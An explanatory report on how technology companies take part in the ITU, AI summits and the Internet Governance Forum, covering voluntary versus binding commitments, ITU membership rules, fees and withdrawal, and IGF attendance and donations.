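# Voluntary commitments by technology companies in international AI and internet governance forums

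## Who is bound in international technology forums

Technology companies take part in many of the international meetings where governments discuss telecommunications, the internet and artificial intelligence (AI). Their engineers sit on technical committees of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Their policy staff speak at internet governance conferences, and several companies have signed pledges at AI summits. Companies at these meetings usually sign voluntary commitments, which are public promises they were free not to make. Few of these promises create a legal duty. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that much of global AI policy nevertheless relies on them.

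A state and a company at the same forum can be bound differently. In Global Affairs Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the foreign minister announced that Canada had signed a treaty on AI and human rights on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. If Canada ratifies the treaty, it will owe legal duties to the other parties. The Canadian delegation to the summit included Cohere, a developer of language models, according to BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*. Cohere could not have signed the treaty, which is open to states and the European Union. It had joined a list of voluntary commitments to the White House in September 2023, but these created no such legal duties.

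Signing is also only a first step for a state. The convention takes effect after five parties have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that drew it up. By mid-2026, the Council of Europe counted 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The treaty was still not in force more than a year after the Paris ceremony, a delay that matters when comparing binding law with voluntary commitments.

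### Why treaties reach companies through states

A treaty is an agreement between states, sometimes joined by bodies that states have created, such as the EU. Companies are not parties because international law gives them no general power to make treaties. States usually don't need them as parties either, since each state can impose a treaty's requirements on the companies in its territory. Non-binding texts between governments tend to follow the same pattern. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes that the AI recommendation of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, addresses governments, as most international law does, and offers companies only "ethical guidance".

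The ITU constitution binds companies indirectly, through member states. Under Article 4, two sets of regulations bind every member state, one on radio and one on international telecommunication services. Article 6 obliges each state to impose these rules on the "operating agencies" it has authorised. That term covers any company running an installation that carries international telecommunication services or could cause harmful interference to them. A telephone or satellite operator is therefore bound by the rules through a national statute or a licence condition. A company that trains AI models and runs no network of its own seems to fall outside the definition, in which case the regulations do not bind it even indirectly.

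The second set, the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), is slightly less clear about who is bound. The 2012 version has a clause introducing provisions "applicable to" operators, and another provision directs operators to agree among themselves on the routes their traffic takes. Hill (2024), a non-government member of the expert group reviewing the ITRs, objected to both in *Items for the Final Report Annex*, arguing that a treaty should contain only the rights and duties of states and "should not purport to have direct effects on private sector entities". A state that wants to bind its companies can pass a law. Hill's own proposals on AI place the duty on states. One would require member states to ensure that builders of AI systems used in the international network are accountable for what those systems produce.

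According to the ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026), some members of the group thought Article 6 made references to private parties unnecessary, some thought a revised text might well include them, and some saw no need to discuss the matter. The group also reached no consensus on what to do with the regulations as a whole. Member states took the question to the ITU's top conference in Doha in November 2026, but the agency's closing announcement gave no details of how they had resolved it, as CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported. The outcome probably matters less to companies than the length of the argument suggests, because Article 6 leaves it to states to impose the rules whether or not the treaty mentions operators.

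The Council of Europe convention requires each party to address the risks that private actors create with AI, but gives states more latitude in how they do so. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, includes declarations by the EU and Ukraine on their approaches. The EU will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies through its AI Act, a detailed statute, while Ukraine undertook to take "other appropriate measures". The treaty's effect on a company can therefore vary considerably with where it does business.

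### Voluntary, non-binding and enforceable

"Voluntary" and "non-binding" mean different things. A commitment is voluntary if the company could have refused to make it. A non-binding commitment creates no legal duty, so breaking it is not in itself unlawful. Enforcement is a separate matter and means any consequence that someone other than the company can impose for a breach, from public criticism to a fine.

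A company can bind itself voluntarily by signing a commercial contract. Some companies that run internet domain endings have made public promises through their contracts with ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the domain name system. Telecommunication operators sometimes cite the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty between states, in their commercial agreements, which can turn a rule written for states into a duty between two companies. Members of the ITU expert group who surveyed one region found operators doing this, while members who surveyed another region found no operator using the regulations at all.

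A binding rule may also have little enforcement. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported that commentators criticized the Council of Europe convention for this as soon as the first governments signed it.

Breaking a non-binding pledge can still have consequences for a company. Wang and colleagues had no power over the companies that made promises to the White House, but they scored 16 of them against the text of those promises and published the results by company name. Journalists, customers and legislators can cite a low score. A company that falsely tells customers or investors it is keeping a pledge may also break consumer or securities law, which in many countries covers misleading statements even when the pledge itself is not binding.

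Voluntary commitments can outlast legally binding measures. Wang and colleagues class President Biden's executive order on AI as mandatory, but the next administration rescinded it, while the voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House remained in place.

### Three kinds of forum

A company's options differ by type of forum. In an intergovernmental body, such as the ITU, states are the full members and make the decisions. In a multistakeholder forum, governments, companies, technical bodies and civil society take part side by side. The main example is the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting convened by the UN. A summit is a single event that a host government organises, even when it belongs to a series.

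| | Intergovernmental body (ITU) | Multistakeholder forum (Internet Governance Forum) | Summit (AI summits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend | As a paying member of a sector, or inside a state's delegation | By registering | Usually at the host's invitation |
| Speak | In the technical work of its sector | Alongside governments | When the host offers a place |
| Vote | Not in treaty conferences | No one votes | No company vote |
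| Pay | A yearly contribution | Optional donations | No membership fee |
| Sign | No treaties | Usually nothing to sign | Company pledges |

Companies can take part in an international forum without making its decisions. Gibson (2026) reports in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that more than 3,000 delegates, including some from the private sector, came to Doha, but the outcomes were those of 179 member states. Companies that pay to join one of the ITU's three sectors, known as Sector Members, help write technical recommendations in that sector. The ITU constitution also leaves each state free to choose its own delegation and to include company staff, who then sit with the state. Companies can have an even weaker role in treaty negotiations. The Council of Europe notes that private-sector representatives contributed to the AI convention as observers.

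Summits have looser rules, which can change with the host. The AI series ran from Bletchley Park in 2023 through Seoul and Paris to New Delhi in 2026. The Paris statement (CNW, 2025) describes participants from over 100 countries and lists companies next to governments and researchers. At Seoul in 2024, companies signed the series' best-known pledge on the safety of advanced AI. In its overview of international AI instruments, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts one binding instrument and treats the rest, which include the summit pledges, as soft law. Soft law is the usual term for texts that guide behaviour without creating legal duties.

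Companies have made some important promises outside all three kinds of forum. They made the White House commitments to one government. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, wrote a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and companies now publish reports on their compliance with it through the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

### Attending, belonging and keeping a promise

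"Withdrawal" can refer to three separate acts. A company can stop attending meetings, which is easy to see and easy to reverse. It can give up its membership or remove its name from a list of signatories, if either exists. Or it can stop keeping a promise, which may not be visible from outside. According to Wang and colleagues, a company may claim to take part but do nothing, carry out only part of what it promised, or act so opaquely that no one can tell whether it kept its promise.

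Membership, attendance and compliance need not go together. A company could let its ITU membership lapse but keep following the technical standards it helped to write, because its customers' equipment depends on them. Another could send its chief executive to every summit after quietly dropping the pledge it signed at an earlier one. Counting members or attendees therefore wouldn't show which companies follow a forum's standards or keep their pledges.

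Under the ITU constitution, a member state that wants to leave must send a formal notice, called a denunciation, and its membership obligations continue for a year after the Secretary-General receives it. Company pledges often have no comparable requirements. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of AI governance arrangements, finds that leading AI laboratories revise their commitments unilaterally.

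Readers can compare company commitments by asking the same five questions about each. A state's position in the ITU is a useful benchmark because all five can be answered from the ITU constitution.

1. What did the company promise? An ITU member state promises to follow the Union's rules and to impose them on its operators. Company pledges are often vaguer, and a vague promise is hard to break.
2. To whom? The state owes its duties to the other member states. A company may have promised something to one government, to a contract partner or to the public at large, and in the last case it may be unclear who is entitled to complain.
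3. Who checks? ITU members undertake to inform one another of infringements. For a company the checker could be an auditor, a regulator, a group of academics or no one.
4. What does a breach cost? One state can pursue another through diplomacy and, if that fails, arbitration.
5. How does a company leave? The state gives a year's notice. For a company the answer may be a letter, a deleted web page or silence.

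### The case for voluntary pledges and the case against

Good evidence suggests that voluntary commitments can be obtained faster than agreement on treaties. The ITU has convened three successive expert groups on the International Telecommunication Regulations since 2017. They held sixteen meetings in total, and the last group finished in 2026 without agreeing on a next step. The White House, by contrast, obtained commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023 and from eight more that September. However, how quickly companies sign commitments does not show how quickly they act on them.

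Another attraction of voluntary commitments is that a company can apply one pledge in every country where it operates. Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary measures can harmonise practice across very different legal systems. They also think these measures give companies room to learn, since companies can try different ways of meeting a goal without designing everything around legal risk. The White House text is consistent with this view, as companies said they intended to follow it until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

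However, Wang and colleagues list drawbacks of voluntary commitments, including the absence of penalties and, often, of any monitoring. A pledge can make a company appear to be taking serious action when it has changed nothing. Willing companies may also struggle, because some measures work only if a whole supply chain adopts them, and a voluntary text is less likely to bring that about.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* raises a different objection, that laboratories write the commitments, define the risks and choose the tests, while people affected by the systems have no way to contest decisions to release them. It rates the laboratories' commitments as "failing" on four of its six criteria and "strained" on the other two. These ratings are judgements based on political theory, not measurements of conduct, and the paper acknowledges that one of the "strained" ratings could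 reasonably have been "failing". But the objection weakens the argument from reach, because no particular country's public has shaped a safety policy that is identical everywhere.

Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the pledge. A pledge did harm if it delayed a law with inspectors and fines, but if the alternative was nothing, even patchy compliance is a gain, provided the companies did something they would not have done anyway. That last condition is hard for outsiders to test. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did on each commitment, partly to show whether signing had changed its behaviour.

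## Company membership of the International Telecommunication Union

A company can join the ITU's technical work as a Sector Member or an Associate. The ITU has three sectors, which deal with radiocommunication, technical standards and development, and a Sector Member can belong to more than one. Associates pay less and take part in a single study group, one of the committees that draft technical texts within a sector. Most of the rules for both are in the *Convention of the International Telecommunication Union* (1992), a treaty that supplements the ITU constitution and that member states have amended several times.

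### Joining with a government's approval

Article 19 of the ITU Convention requires a company to have the approval of "the Member State concerned" before it can join. One category of applicant covers recognised telecommunication operators, scientific or industrial organisations, and financial or development institutions. An industrial organisation here means one that studies telecommunication problems or designs or makes telecommunication equipment. Companies that fit none of these descriptions can apply as "other entities dealing with telecommunication matters". An AI model developer that makes no network equipment would probably have to apply in this second category, which carries fewer rights.

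A company normally applies to its government, which approves the request and forwards it to the ITU Secretary-General. Some governments let companies apply to the Secretary-General directly. In that case, the Secretary-General checks that the company's purposes fit those of the Union and asks the government for its approval. If the government does not object within four months, it receives a reminder, and if it does not object within another four months, the application counts as approved. If the government objects, the process stops and the company has to take the matter up with the government. A government can also leave the whole decision to the Secretary-General.

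"Other entities" must also be confirmed by the ITU Council, a group of 48 member states that supervises the organisation between its main conferences. In practice, the Secretary-General admits them provisionally and the Council confirms them later. The ITU's *Provisional participation of entities dealing with telecommunication matters* (2026) lists those admitted in 2025 and the government that approved each one. Cognizant, an IT services company based in the United States, joined the standards sector with British approval. So a company does not necessarily need approval from the government of the country where it is based, and a multinational may have some choice about which government to ask.

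### Taking part without a vote

The constitution entitles Sector Members to "participate fully" in the activities of their sector. They can provide the chairs and vice-chairs of its meetings, and they take part in adopting the questions a study group will work on and the technical texts that result. A company employee can therefore chair a meeting that government officials attend as ordinary participants.

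Sector Members cannot vote at study group meetings, sector assemblies or treaty conferences, so their influence in the study groups and assemblies depends on the group reaching agreement without a vote. Global Partners Digital's *International Telecommunication Union*, a guide for civil society groups, describes decision-making at ITU meetings as reserved for governments. The Convention makes a narrow exception when a state sends no official delegation to a sector assembly or a development conference, in which case the state's recognised operators share a single vote. A state can also authorise a Sector Member to act on its behalf if it has approved that member.

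Associates have less say. They can contribute to the work of their chosen study group, but under the Convention they cannot take part in its decisions or its liaison with other groups.

Sector Members may also ask to observe the Council, which restricts their number and how they are chosen. The ITU's *Invitation to attend as observers to the 2026 session of the Council* (2026) went out on 13 February and gave companies until 20 February to express interest in a session that opened in late April.

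Access to the Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest decision-making body, depends on a member's category. According to the ITU's *Virtual training on preparation of proposals for PP-26* (2026), the ITU invited Sector Members that are operators or industrial organisations to the November 2026 conference in Doha, but not Associates or universities. The invitation, *Plenipotentiary Conference (PP-26)* (2025), set a fee of CHF 7,991.60 per organisation, regardless of how many people it sent. It was not addressed to Sector Members in the "other entities" category, which includes Cognizant and AST SpaceMobile, an American company building satellites that connect to ordinary mobile phones. Neither company could send observers in its own right, although a government could still have included their staff in its delegation.

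### Recommendations are voluntary

Much of what companies do in the ITU goes into its Recommendations, the voluntary technical standards that study groups write. The ITU's *Collection of the basic texts of the International Telecommunication Union* (2023) reproduces the constitution's list of the Union's legal instruments, which includes the constitution itself, the Convention and the two sets of binding regulations, but not Recommendations. A company has to follow a Recommendation only when a law requires it or when the company accepts it in a contract, such as one to supply equipment to a network operator.

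Commercial pressure can also lead companies to follow ITU Recommendations. The H.264 video compression format is a Recommendation, and a phone that did not support it would be unable to play many videos. But this pressure comes from customers and applies equally to members and non-members. ITU membership rules do not require a company's products to follow a Recommendation, even one the company helped to write.

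Companies have the most influence on purely technical subjects. A study group can adopt a technical Recommendation without formally consulting the member states, and the text then has the same status as one approved by a full assembly of the sector. The Convention does not allow this quicker route for Recommendations that have policy or regulatory implications, such as those on tariffs and numbering plans, or for any whose scope is in doubt. A standard for how two AI systems exchange data would probably qualify, but one on when an operator may let an AI system cut off a customer probably would not.

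Companies also help adopt non-binding texts at the ITU's policy forum. Gibson (2026), in *Global dialogue shapes unified digital policy priorities*, reports that representatives of industry, governments, universities and civil society adopted a set of Opinions there in September 2026, after three days in the Bahamas. Opinions, like Recommendations, are not on the list of legal instruments. Companies can at most observe when states amend the binding texts.

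### Fees in 2026 and 2027

Companies pay an annual contribution for each ITU sector they join. The ITU's *Biennial budget of the Union for 2026-2027* (2025) sets the unit of contribution for Sector Members at CHF 63,600, a fifth of the unit for member states. Each member chooses how many units, or what fraction of one, to pay. The minimum is half a unit in the radiocommunication and standards sectors, and an eighth in the development sector, or a sixteenth for members from developing countries.

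| Sector | Lowest yearly fee, Sector Member | Yearly fee, Associate |
|---|---|---|
| Radiocommunication | CHF 31,800 | CHF 10,600 |
| Standardization | CHF 31,800 | CHF 10,600 |
| Development | CHF 7,950 (developing countries: CHF 3,975) | CHF 3,975 (developing countries: CHF 1,987.50) |
| All three | CHF 71,550 | |

A company from a developed country can join all three sectors for CHF 71,550 a year. The five organisations in the "other entities" category that joined the radio or standards sector in 2025 all chose the minimum contribution. Associates in those two sectors can apparently pay less than the standard CHF 10,600, because six of the nine admitted in the same category that year contributed a sixteenth of a unit, or CHF 3,975.

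Membership fees are small for a large technology company, but Global Partners Digital lists them among the obstacles to civil society participation. Non-profit bodies can apply for an exemption only if they are regional or international organisations and let the ITU into their own meetings free of charge.

The ITU does not depend heavily on any one company. Its budget estimates for 2026 include CHF 14.1 million from all Sector Members, about 9 per cent of that year's budget, and CHF 113.2 million from member states. Charges for processing satellite network filings should bring in slightly more than Sector Members' fees, at CHF 14.5 million. If a company paying the minimum fee in all three sectors left, the ITU would lose less than 0.05 per cent of its budget.

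Fees may change after 2027. According to an ITU record of the 2026 Council session, future talks on the contributory unit "might also consider" what Sector Members and Associates pay. Even if they do not, an increase for governments would raise companies' fees, because the Convention ties the company unit to the state unit.

### Leaving by notice

A Sector Member leaves by notifying the Secretary-General, and under the current Convention its departure takes effect six months later. In some older copies of the text the period is one year, which still applies to member states leaving the Union. The clause on Sector Members was last amended in 2006, and the conferences of 2014, 2018 and 2022 did not amend the Convention. Any amendment agreed in Doha would take effect only at a later date, and only between states that had ratified it.

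Under the Convention, a company can leave on six months' notice without giving a reason. It owes fees until the end of the month in which its exit takes effect. If it gave notice on 10 March 2027, it would cease to be a member on 10 September and pay fees up to 30 September. A company paying the minimum in all three sectors would owe about CHF 35,800 for the six months, plus fees for the rest of the final month.

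A company that leaves the ITU loses its place in the study groups and little else. It can still use the Recommendations, which the ITU publishes free online. An operator that resigns must still follow the ITU's binding regulations, which apply to it through its government.

The approving government can also end a company's membership "where appropriate", a phrase the Convention does not define, with the same six months' notice. A government could presumably use this power against a company whose conduct it disliked, but the clause neither requires it to act nor lists any conduct as grounds.

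### Leaving by not paying

The ITU's *Arrears and special arrears accounts* (2026) sets out the timetable for penalizing late payment. A Sector Member or Associate faces suspension if it has not paid 180 days after its contribution fell due. The ITU excludes it 90 days after it receives notice of the suspension, unless it has agreed a repayment schedule. The Secretary-General may apply these deadlines flexibly to keep members and recover old debts.

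Unpaid fees also bear interest, at a yearly rate of 3 per cent from the fourth month of the financial year and 6 per cent from the seventh. A company that left a fee of CHF 31,800 unpaid for the whole year would owe just under CHF 1,200 in interest.

A member state loses its vote only when its arrears equal or exceed its contributions for the two preceding years, whereas a company can lose its membership within about nine months. This may help to explain why unpaid contributions from Sector Members and other non-state participants fell from CHF 11.2 million at the end of 2018 to CHF 1.0 million at the end of 2025, while those of member states rose from CHF 8.7 million to CHF 13.2 million.

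The Secretary-General's report attributes the fall to both sanctions and efforts to "wipe off irrecoverable debts", but does not separate the CHF 10.2 million into payments and write-offs, so the fall does not prove that companies have become better payers. Some debts may also have moved into repayment agreements, which the accounts show separately without distinguishing companies from states. The balance of those agreements, including cancelled ones, grew by about CHF 3.1 million over the same period. Across all debtors, the ITU collected only 5 per cent of the amounts it had set aside as doubtful in 2024 and 21 per cent in 2025.

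In March 2026 the Secretary-General asked the ITU Council to cancel CHF 395,763 owed by 30 Sector Members and other organisations, of which CHF 278,144 was principal and the rest interest. This equals nearly two-fifths of the contributions that non-state participants still owed at the end of 2025. The 30 had either gone into court-supervised liquidation or still not paid after the ITU exhausted its attempts to recover the debt. The largest debtor was CANTV, the Venezuelan telephone company, which owed almost CHF 118,000. The list also includes several universities and some well-established manufacturers, among them Tektronix and Space Systems Loral.

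In 23 of the 30 cases the debt relates to a single year, which is roughly what one would expect if the ITU cuts off non-payers before a second full year's fee builds up. eCurrency, a company in Oakland, owed CHF 31,800 for 2019, exactly one year's minimum fee in the radio or standards sector, and interest had since added CHF 15,088. So some companies have in effect left the ITU by ceasing to pay, which may have been cheaper than sending a letter of denunciation if they were willing to ignore the reminders.

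### Who the members are

Recent admissions suggest that the ITU attracts a wide range of organisations but has not become a forum for AI laboratories. In 2025 the "other entities" category gained 14 Sector Members and 13 Associates. The new Sector Members included the law firm DLA Piper, an energy company from the Chinese province of Jiangsu, the organisation that runs China's national internet domain, and the Geneva AI Governance Institute. None developed frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. This is limited evidence, because a frontier developer could have joined in an earlier year or, if it also makes network equipment, in the industrial category.

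Policy Impact Partners, another new member, joined two sectors. Law firms and consultancies may speak for technology clients that are not on the membership list, so the list is an imperfect guide to whose interests are represented.

At the end of 2025 the category had 58 Sector Members, some of them in more than one sector, and 55 Associates. The 14 new memberships made up 18 per cent of its 76 sector memberships, which points to growth, turnover or both. Fee income is a rougher measure and also covers organisations that are not companies. The ITU received CHF 27.8 million from Sector Members in 2022 and 2023 together and expects CHF 28.2 million in 2026 and 2027, an increase of under 2 per cent. The fee per unit appears not to have changed in that time, since the half-unit fee that eCurrency left unpaid in 2019 is the same as today's. Income from the radio sector is up by about 3 per cent,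 and income from the standards sector is down by about 1 per cent. The AI boom has therefore brought no visible surge of paying members into the standards sector, which AI companies would have most reason to join.

### AI for Good and the Doha conference

AI companies can appear at ITU events without joining any sector. The best known of these events is the AI for Good summit in Geneva, where companies give talks and exhibit products. The 2026 summit took place in July, while countries were debating global AI governance (Euronews, *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva as countries debate*, 2026). Speaking at the summit does not give a company a Sector Member's rights in the study groups or subject it to a member's fees and notice periods.

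The Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, held from 9 to 27 November 2026, decided what the ITU will do about AI over the next four years. According to CircleID, member states agreed to advance AI standards for security and interoperability. At the close, 158 states signed the Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions.

Before Doha, there was a dispute over whether the ITU should also work on AI governance. Member states had adopted a resolution on AI and telecommunications in 2022, and six proposals to revise it were submitted for Doha. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, describes five of them as modest. The sixth, from the United States, would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout and barred ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics.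 Rutkowski wanted to keep the resolution. If the American text had passed unchanged, companies could presumably have kept writing technical standards for AI in the study groups, but the ITU could not have helped governments to regulate it.

The agreed priorities are compatible with either result, since standards for security and interoperability could continue under the American text too. Only authorised ITU users can open the provisional Final Acts, so the public cannot yet check how states settled the point or whether they changed anything about company membership. Internet companies also had reason to follow other proposals at the conference, which dealt with the security of the domain name system and the economics of interconnection, including who pays when networks exchange traffic. The conference works from proposals by member states, so a company with a view on any of these issues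 first had to persuade a government to adopt it.

### Rules about fees, not conduct

The enforceable terms of ITU membership concern payment and withdrawal. A company that stops paying faces interest, suspension and exclusion on fixed dates, and a company that leaves knows when its obligations end. These rules protect the organisation's income and make departures orderly, but they do not cover what a member does with its technology. The Convention sets out the conditions of participation mainly in Articles 19 and 33, which cover admission, rights and money. It also requires members that run international telecommunication services to agree on what they owe one another, which is a commercial duty. None of these provisions obliges a company to follow the Recommendations it helped to write, to test its products for safety or to report on its behaviour.

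The ITU asks for written commitments from the non-profit bodies it exempts from fees. In July 2026, Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin sent existing exempt members a letter, *Request for ITU membership fee exemption for the coming four-year period* (Bogdan-Martin, 2026), with a template in which the applicant promises to support the general purposes of its sector, follow the ITU's rules and procedures, and accept removal from the membership list under the Council's criteria. These promises concern only how an organisation behaves inside the ITU. An AI company could break every safety pledge it had made elsewhere and remain a Sector Member, as long as it paid on time and its government did not object.

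## Companies at the Internet Governance Forum

Anyone can attend the yearly meeting of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) free of charge, and a company can stop attending without notice, whereas the ITU has membership fees and notice periods. The forum grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in two stages, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Internet governance was one of the most disputed subjects at the summit, which ended by asking the UN Secretary-General to convene a multistakeholder forum to continue the discussion.

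### A mandate to discuss

Paragraphs 72 to 78 of the summit's final document, the Tunis Agenda, set out the forum's mandate. Paragraph 72, which the IGF's *About the Internet Governance Forum* gives in full, lists twelve tasks, most of which are to discuss, advise, exchange information or help others take part. The two that go a little further are to make recommendations "where appropriate" and to assess how far internet governance processes reflect the summit's principles, but neither lets the forum demand anything of a company. Paragraph 77 rules out any oversight function and makes the process non-binding. The other paragraphs mostly cover how the Secretary-General should set up, report on and review the forum.

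The forum adopts no resolutions or treaties. Its written results are summaries by the chair and, since 2017, short "Messages" of the main points. In *Beyond permanence*, a strategy paper based on a forum webinar, Cassa and Esterhuysen (2026) describe the Messages as an overnight selection from what workshop organisers send in, and consider the procedure inadequate. Companies do not sign the Messages and promise nothing by attending, so no one has a commitment to check or a breach to punish. They can withdraw only their staff and money. An executive could announce a pledge during a session, but the forum would have no mandate to follow it up.

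Some participants want the forum to produce more specific results. At the webinar, Jordan Carter of .au, Australia's domain name administrator, suggested a trial in which the forum would develop recommendations on one or two topics a year. Craig Stanley-Adamson, a British official, asked for clearer outcomes but did not want formal decisions. Carter's recommendations would go to policymakers, so companies would still have no commitments to sign.

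### How companies take part

Company staff can propose workshops, speak on panels and run booths. The 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway, had 262 sessions, including 52 workshops and three "business engagement sessions". Between meetings, companies can join the forum's 32 dynamic coalitions, which are self-organised groups on subjects such as child safety online. They can also join its policy networks, one of which has dealt with AI.

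Companies can have more influence through two appointed bodies. The Multistakeholder Advisory Group has 40 members from governments, business, civil society and the technical community. It advises on the programme and oversees the main sessions. The Secretary-General replaces a third of its members each year. The Leadership Panel, set up in 2022, has ten appointed members from different regions and stakeholder groups, plus five who serve because of the offices they hold. It passes the forum's ideas on to bodies that can make decisions. A company employee on either body can help shape the forum's discussions, but the forum itself makes no decisions for them to influence.

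### Who pays

The host government covers most of the cost of each annual meeting. The permanent staff in Geneva depend on voluntary donations to a trust fund run by the UN's economic and social affairs department. Governments, companies and other organisations can give to the fund, but individuals cannot. Some companies also provide in-kind support. The IGF lists Cisco for its video meeting software and Google for an extended YouTube account.

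The IGF's *Status of donors contributions*, updated in February 2026, records the following gifts from companies.

| Donor | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Google | – | $100,000 | – |
| Meta (listed as Facebook) | $40,000 | $50,000 | – |
| Microsoft | – | $10,000 | – |
| TikTok | – | – | $17,864 |
| All companies | $55,000 | $175,000 | $32,864 |
| All donors | $1,603,417 | $1,565,763 | $2,156,212 |
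| Companies' share | 3.4% | 11.2% | 1.5% |

Google, Meta and Microsoft together gave the IGF $160,000 in 2024 and nothing in 2025. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears in the IGF's list of donors, which goes back to 2006. The list may understate the technology industry's contributions because the IGF classes foundations separately. In 2025 the Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $500,000, and a fund named after Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Wendy Schmidt gave $100,000. The IGF does not say whose money the community foundation was passing on.

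The forum could manage without its corporate donors. BTW Media reports that the trust fund spent $1.9 million in 2025 and ended the year with $3.2 million available. At that rate, the year's corporate gifts would have covered about six days of spending. More money would still have helped, because demand for working groups between meetings exceeded what the staff could support, and only four went ahead.

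Larger donors can also set terms. In May 2026 the board of ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, authorised a $1 million gift but asked that none of it support a proposed advocacy role. No company's donations over twenty years add up to that much.

### Are companies withdrawing?

Khandhadai (2024) argues in *Diminishing returns*, an article in the civil society review Global Information Society Watch, that the private sector's presence at IGF and WSIS meetings has declined. The article attributes this partly to a weaker alliance between companies and activists, who once both opposed state censorship. Another explanation is that governments now license, regulate and buy from technology companies, so the two deal with each other directly and often leave civil society out. Companies also gain less from multistakeholder meetings, according to the article, because the meetings have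 too little influence on national decisions.

The evidence for the decline itself is thin. Khandhadai qualifies the claim with "at least from a civil society perspective" and gives no attendance figures. Many of the article's references concern how companies treat activists in poorer countries or behave in conflicts, rather than whether they attend. Khandhadai also accepts that participation varies with the topic and each company's priorities, and names Google, Microsoft, Huawei, Meta and Amazon among those that take part in WSIS.

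Business representatives have described the forum more warmly. According to Digital Watch's *A unified call for a stronger digital future at IGF 2025*, Maarit Palovirta of Connect Europe, a telecommunications trade association, praised it in Lillestrøm as accessible to companies and asked for continuity and simplicity. Barrionuevo wrote in *IGF 2025 in Oslo*, published by the Spanish operator Telefónica, that the meeting had reaffirmed the multistakeholder model. Neither was answering Khandhadai directly, and both come from the network operators' side of the industry, while Khandhadai seems more concerned with platforms.

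Attendance figures give Khandhadai some support. The IGF counts both people who collect a badge at the venue and those who take part online, then reports each stakeholder group's share. It counted just over 10,100 participants in Riyadh in December 2024, 25 per cent of them from the private sector. Six months later, in Lillestrøm, it counted just over 9,400 and reported the private-sector share as 19 per cent in a chart but 14 per cent in the text beside it. The chart's figure is probably more reliable, because only that figure matches the six-point fall the IGF reports. Using it, private-sector participation fell from about 2,500 people to about 1,800.

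A fall in companies' share between two meetings is weak evidence of a trend, especially when the host country changed. Saudi Arabia supplied more on-site participants in Riyadh than any other country, and local firms may have raised the private-sector share there. Governments' share then fell by 21 points in Norway, far more than companies' share did, and no one takes this as a sign that states are abandoning the forum. Both meetings also took place after Khandhadai's article, so they cannot confirm the decline it describes.

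In a headcount, a start-up founder who joins online also counts the same as a Google vice-president on the main stage. In 2025, the private sector made up 10 per cent of participants from developed countries and 23 per cent of those from developing ones. Since just over 70 per cent of all participants came from developed countries, about half of the private-sector participants must have come from developing countries. This suggests that the big American platforms were a small part of the private-sector attendance.

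Donations are easier to trace to particular companies. Cisco last gave money in 2014, Verisign in 2016, Amazon in 2017 and Verizon in 2018. Companies gave about $105,000 a year between 2011 and 2015, excluding the Tides Foundation and the China Energy Fund Committee, which the IGF then classed as private sector. Between 2023 and 2025 they gave about $88,000 a year. Their share of all donations fell more sharply, from 12 to 5 per cent, because other donors gave more.

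Khandhadai's point about direct dealings between companies and governments has better support than the claim of falling attendance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies to the G7 summit, where they discussed regulation with national leaders over lunch. Companies with such access have less need for the IGF, which has no decision-making power. David Souter, the keynote speaker at the webinar that Cassa and Esterhuysen describe, listed major technology companies among the decision-makers who remain unaware of the IGF's work.

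The Association for Progressive Communications, the civil society network that published Khandhadai's article, also published a milder diagnosis in *The Internet Governance Forum*, a December 2026 assessment by someone who has attended almost all the global meetings. The assessment finds that businesses that supply the internet are well represented, while businesses that only use it are much less so. It also raises the question of how much impact the forum has in the boardrooms of Nvidia or Anthropic, which suggests that companies can send policy staff every year without their directors taking much notice.

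### A permanent forum since December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the UN General Assembly made the IGF a permanent UN forum as part of its twenty-year review of WSIS. The forum previously had a temporary mandate, which the Assembly renewed in 2010 and 2015.

The decision left the forum's funding largely unsettled. Resolution 80/173 calls for a stable and sustainable basis with appropriate staff and resources, under the UN's budget procedures. It also asks the Secretary-General to consider a new funding plan, but it does not replace donations with assured income. Months into 2026, the IGF still listed the trust fund's project document for the new period as "to be provided". Participants disagree about how to fund the forum in future. At the April webinar, Stanley-Adamson defended voluntary contributions as part of the forum's past success and called for more private-sector involvement, while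 Mona Gaballa of the Internet Society, a non-profit and major donor, wanted more predictable long-term funding.

The Internet Governance Project (IGP), a research group led by the internet scholar Milton Mueller, objects that the IGF has become an official function of the UN bureaucracy. It argues that this might make internet governance more a matter for states. IGP had proposed ending WSIS so that the IGF could become permanent and independent, alongside bodies such as ICANN.

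Some developing countries had wanted a separate forum for governments only, and the compromise was a governmental track inside the IGF. IGP thinks this part of the settlement could work if governments then take their positions to the other participants. APC views the UN connection more favourably than IGP does, because it thinks multistakeholder discussion works within multilateral institutions and a weaker UN would mean a weaker IGF.

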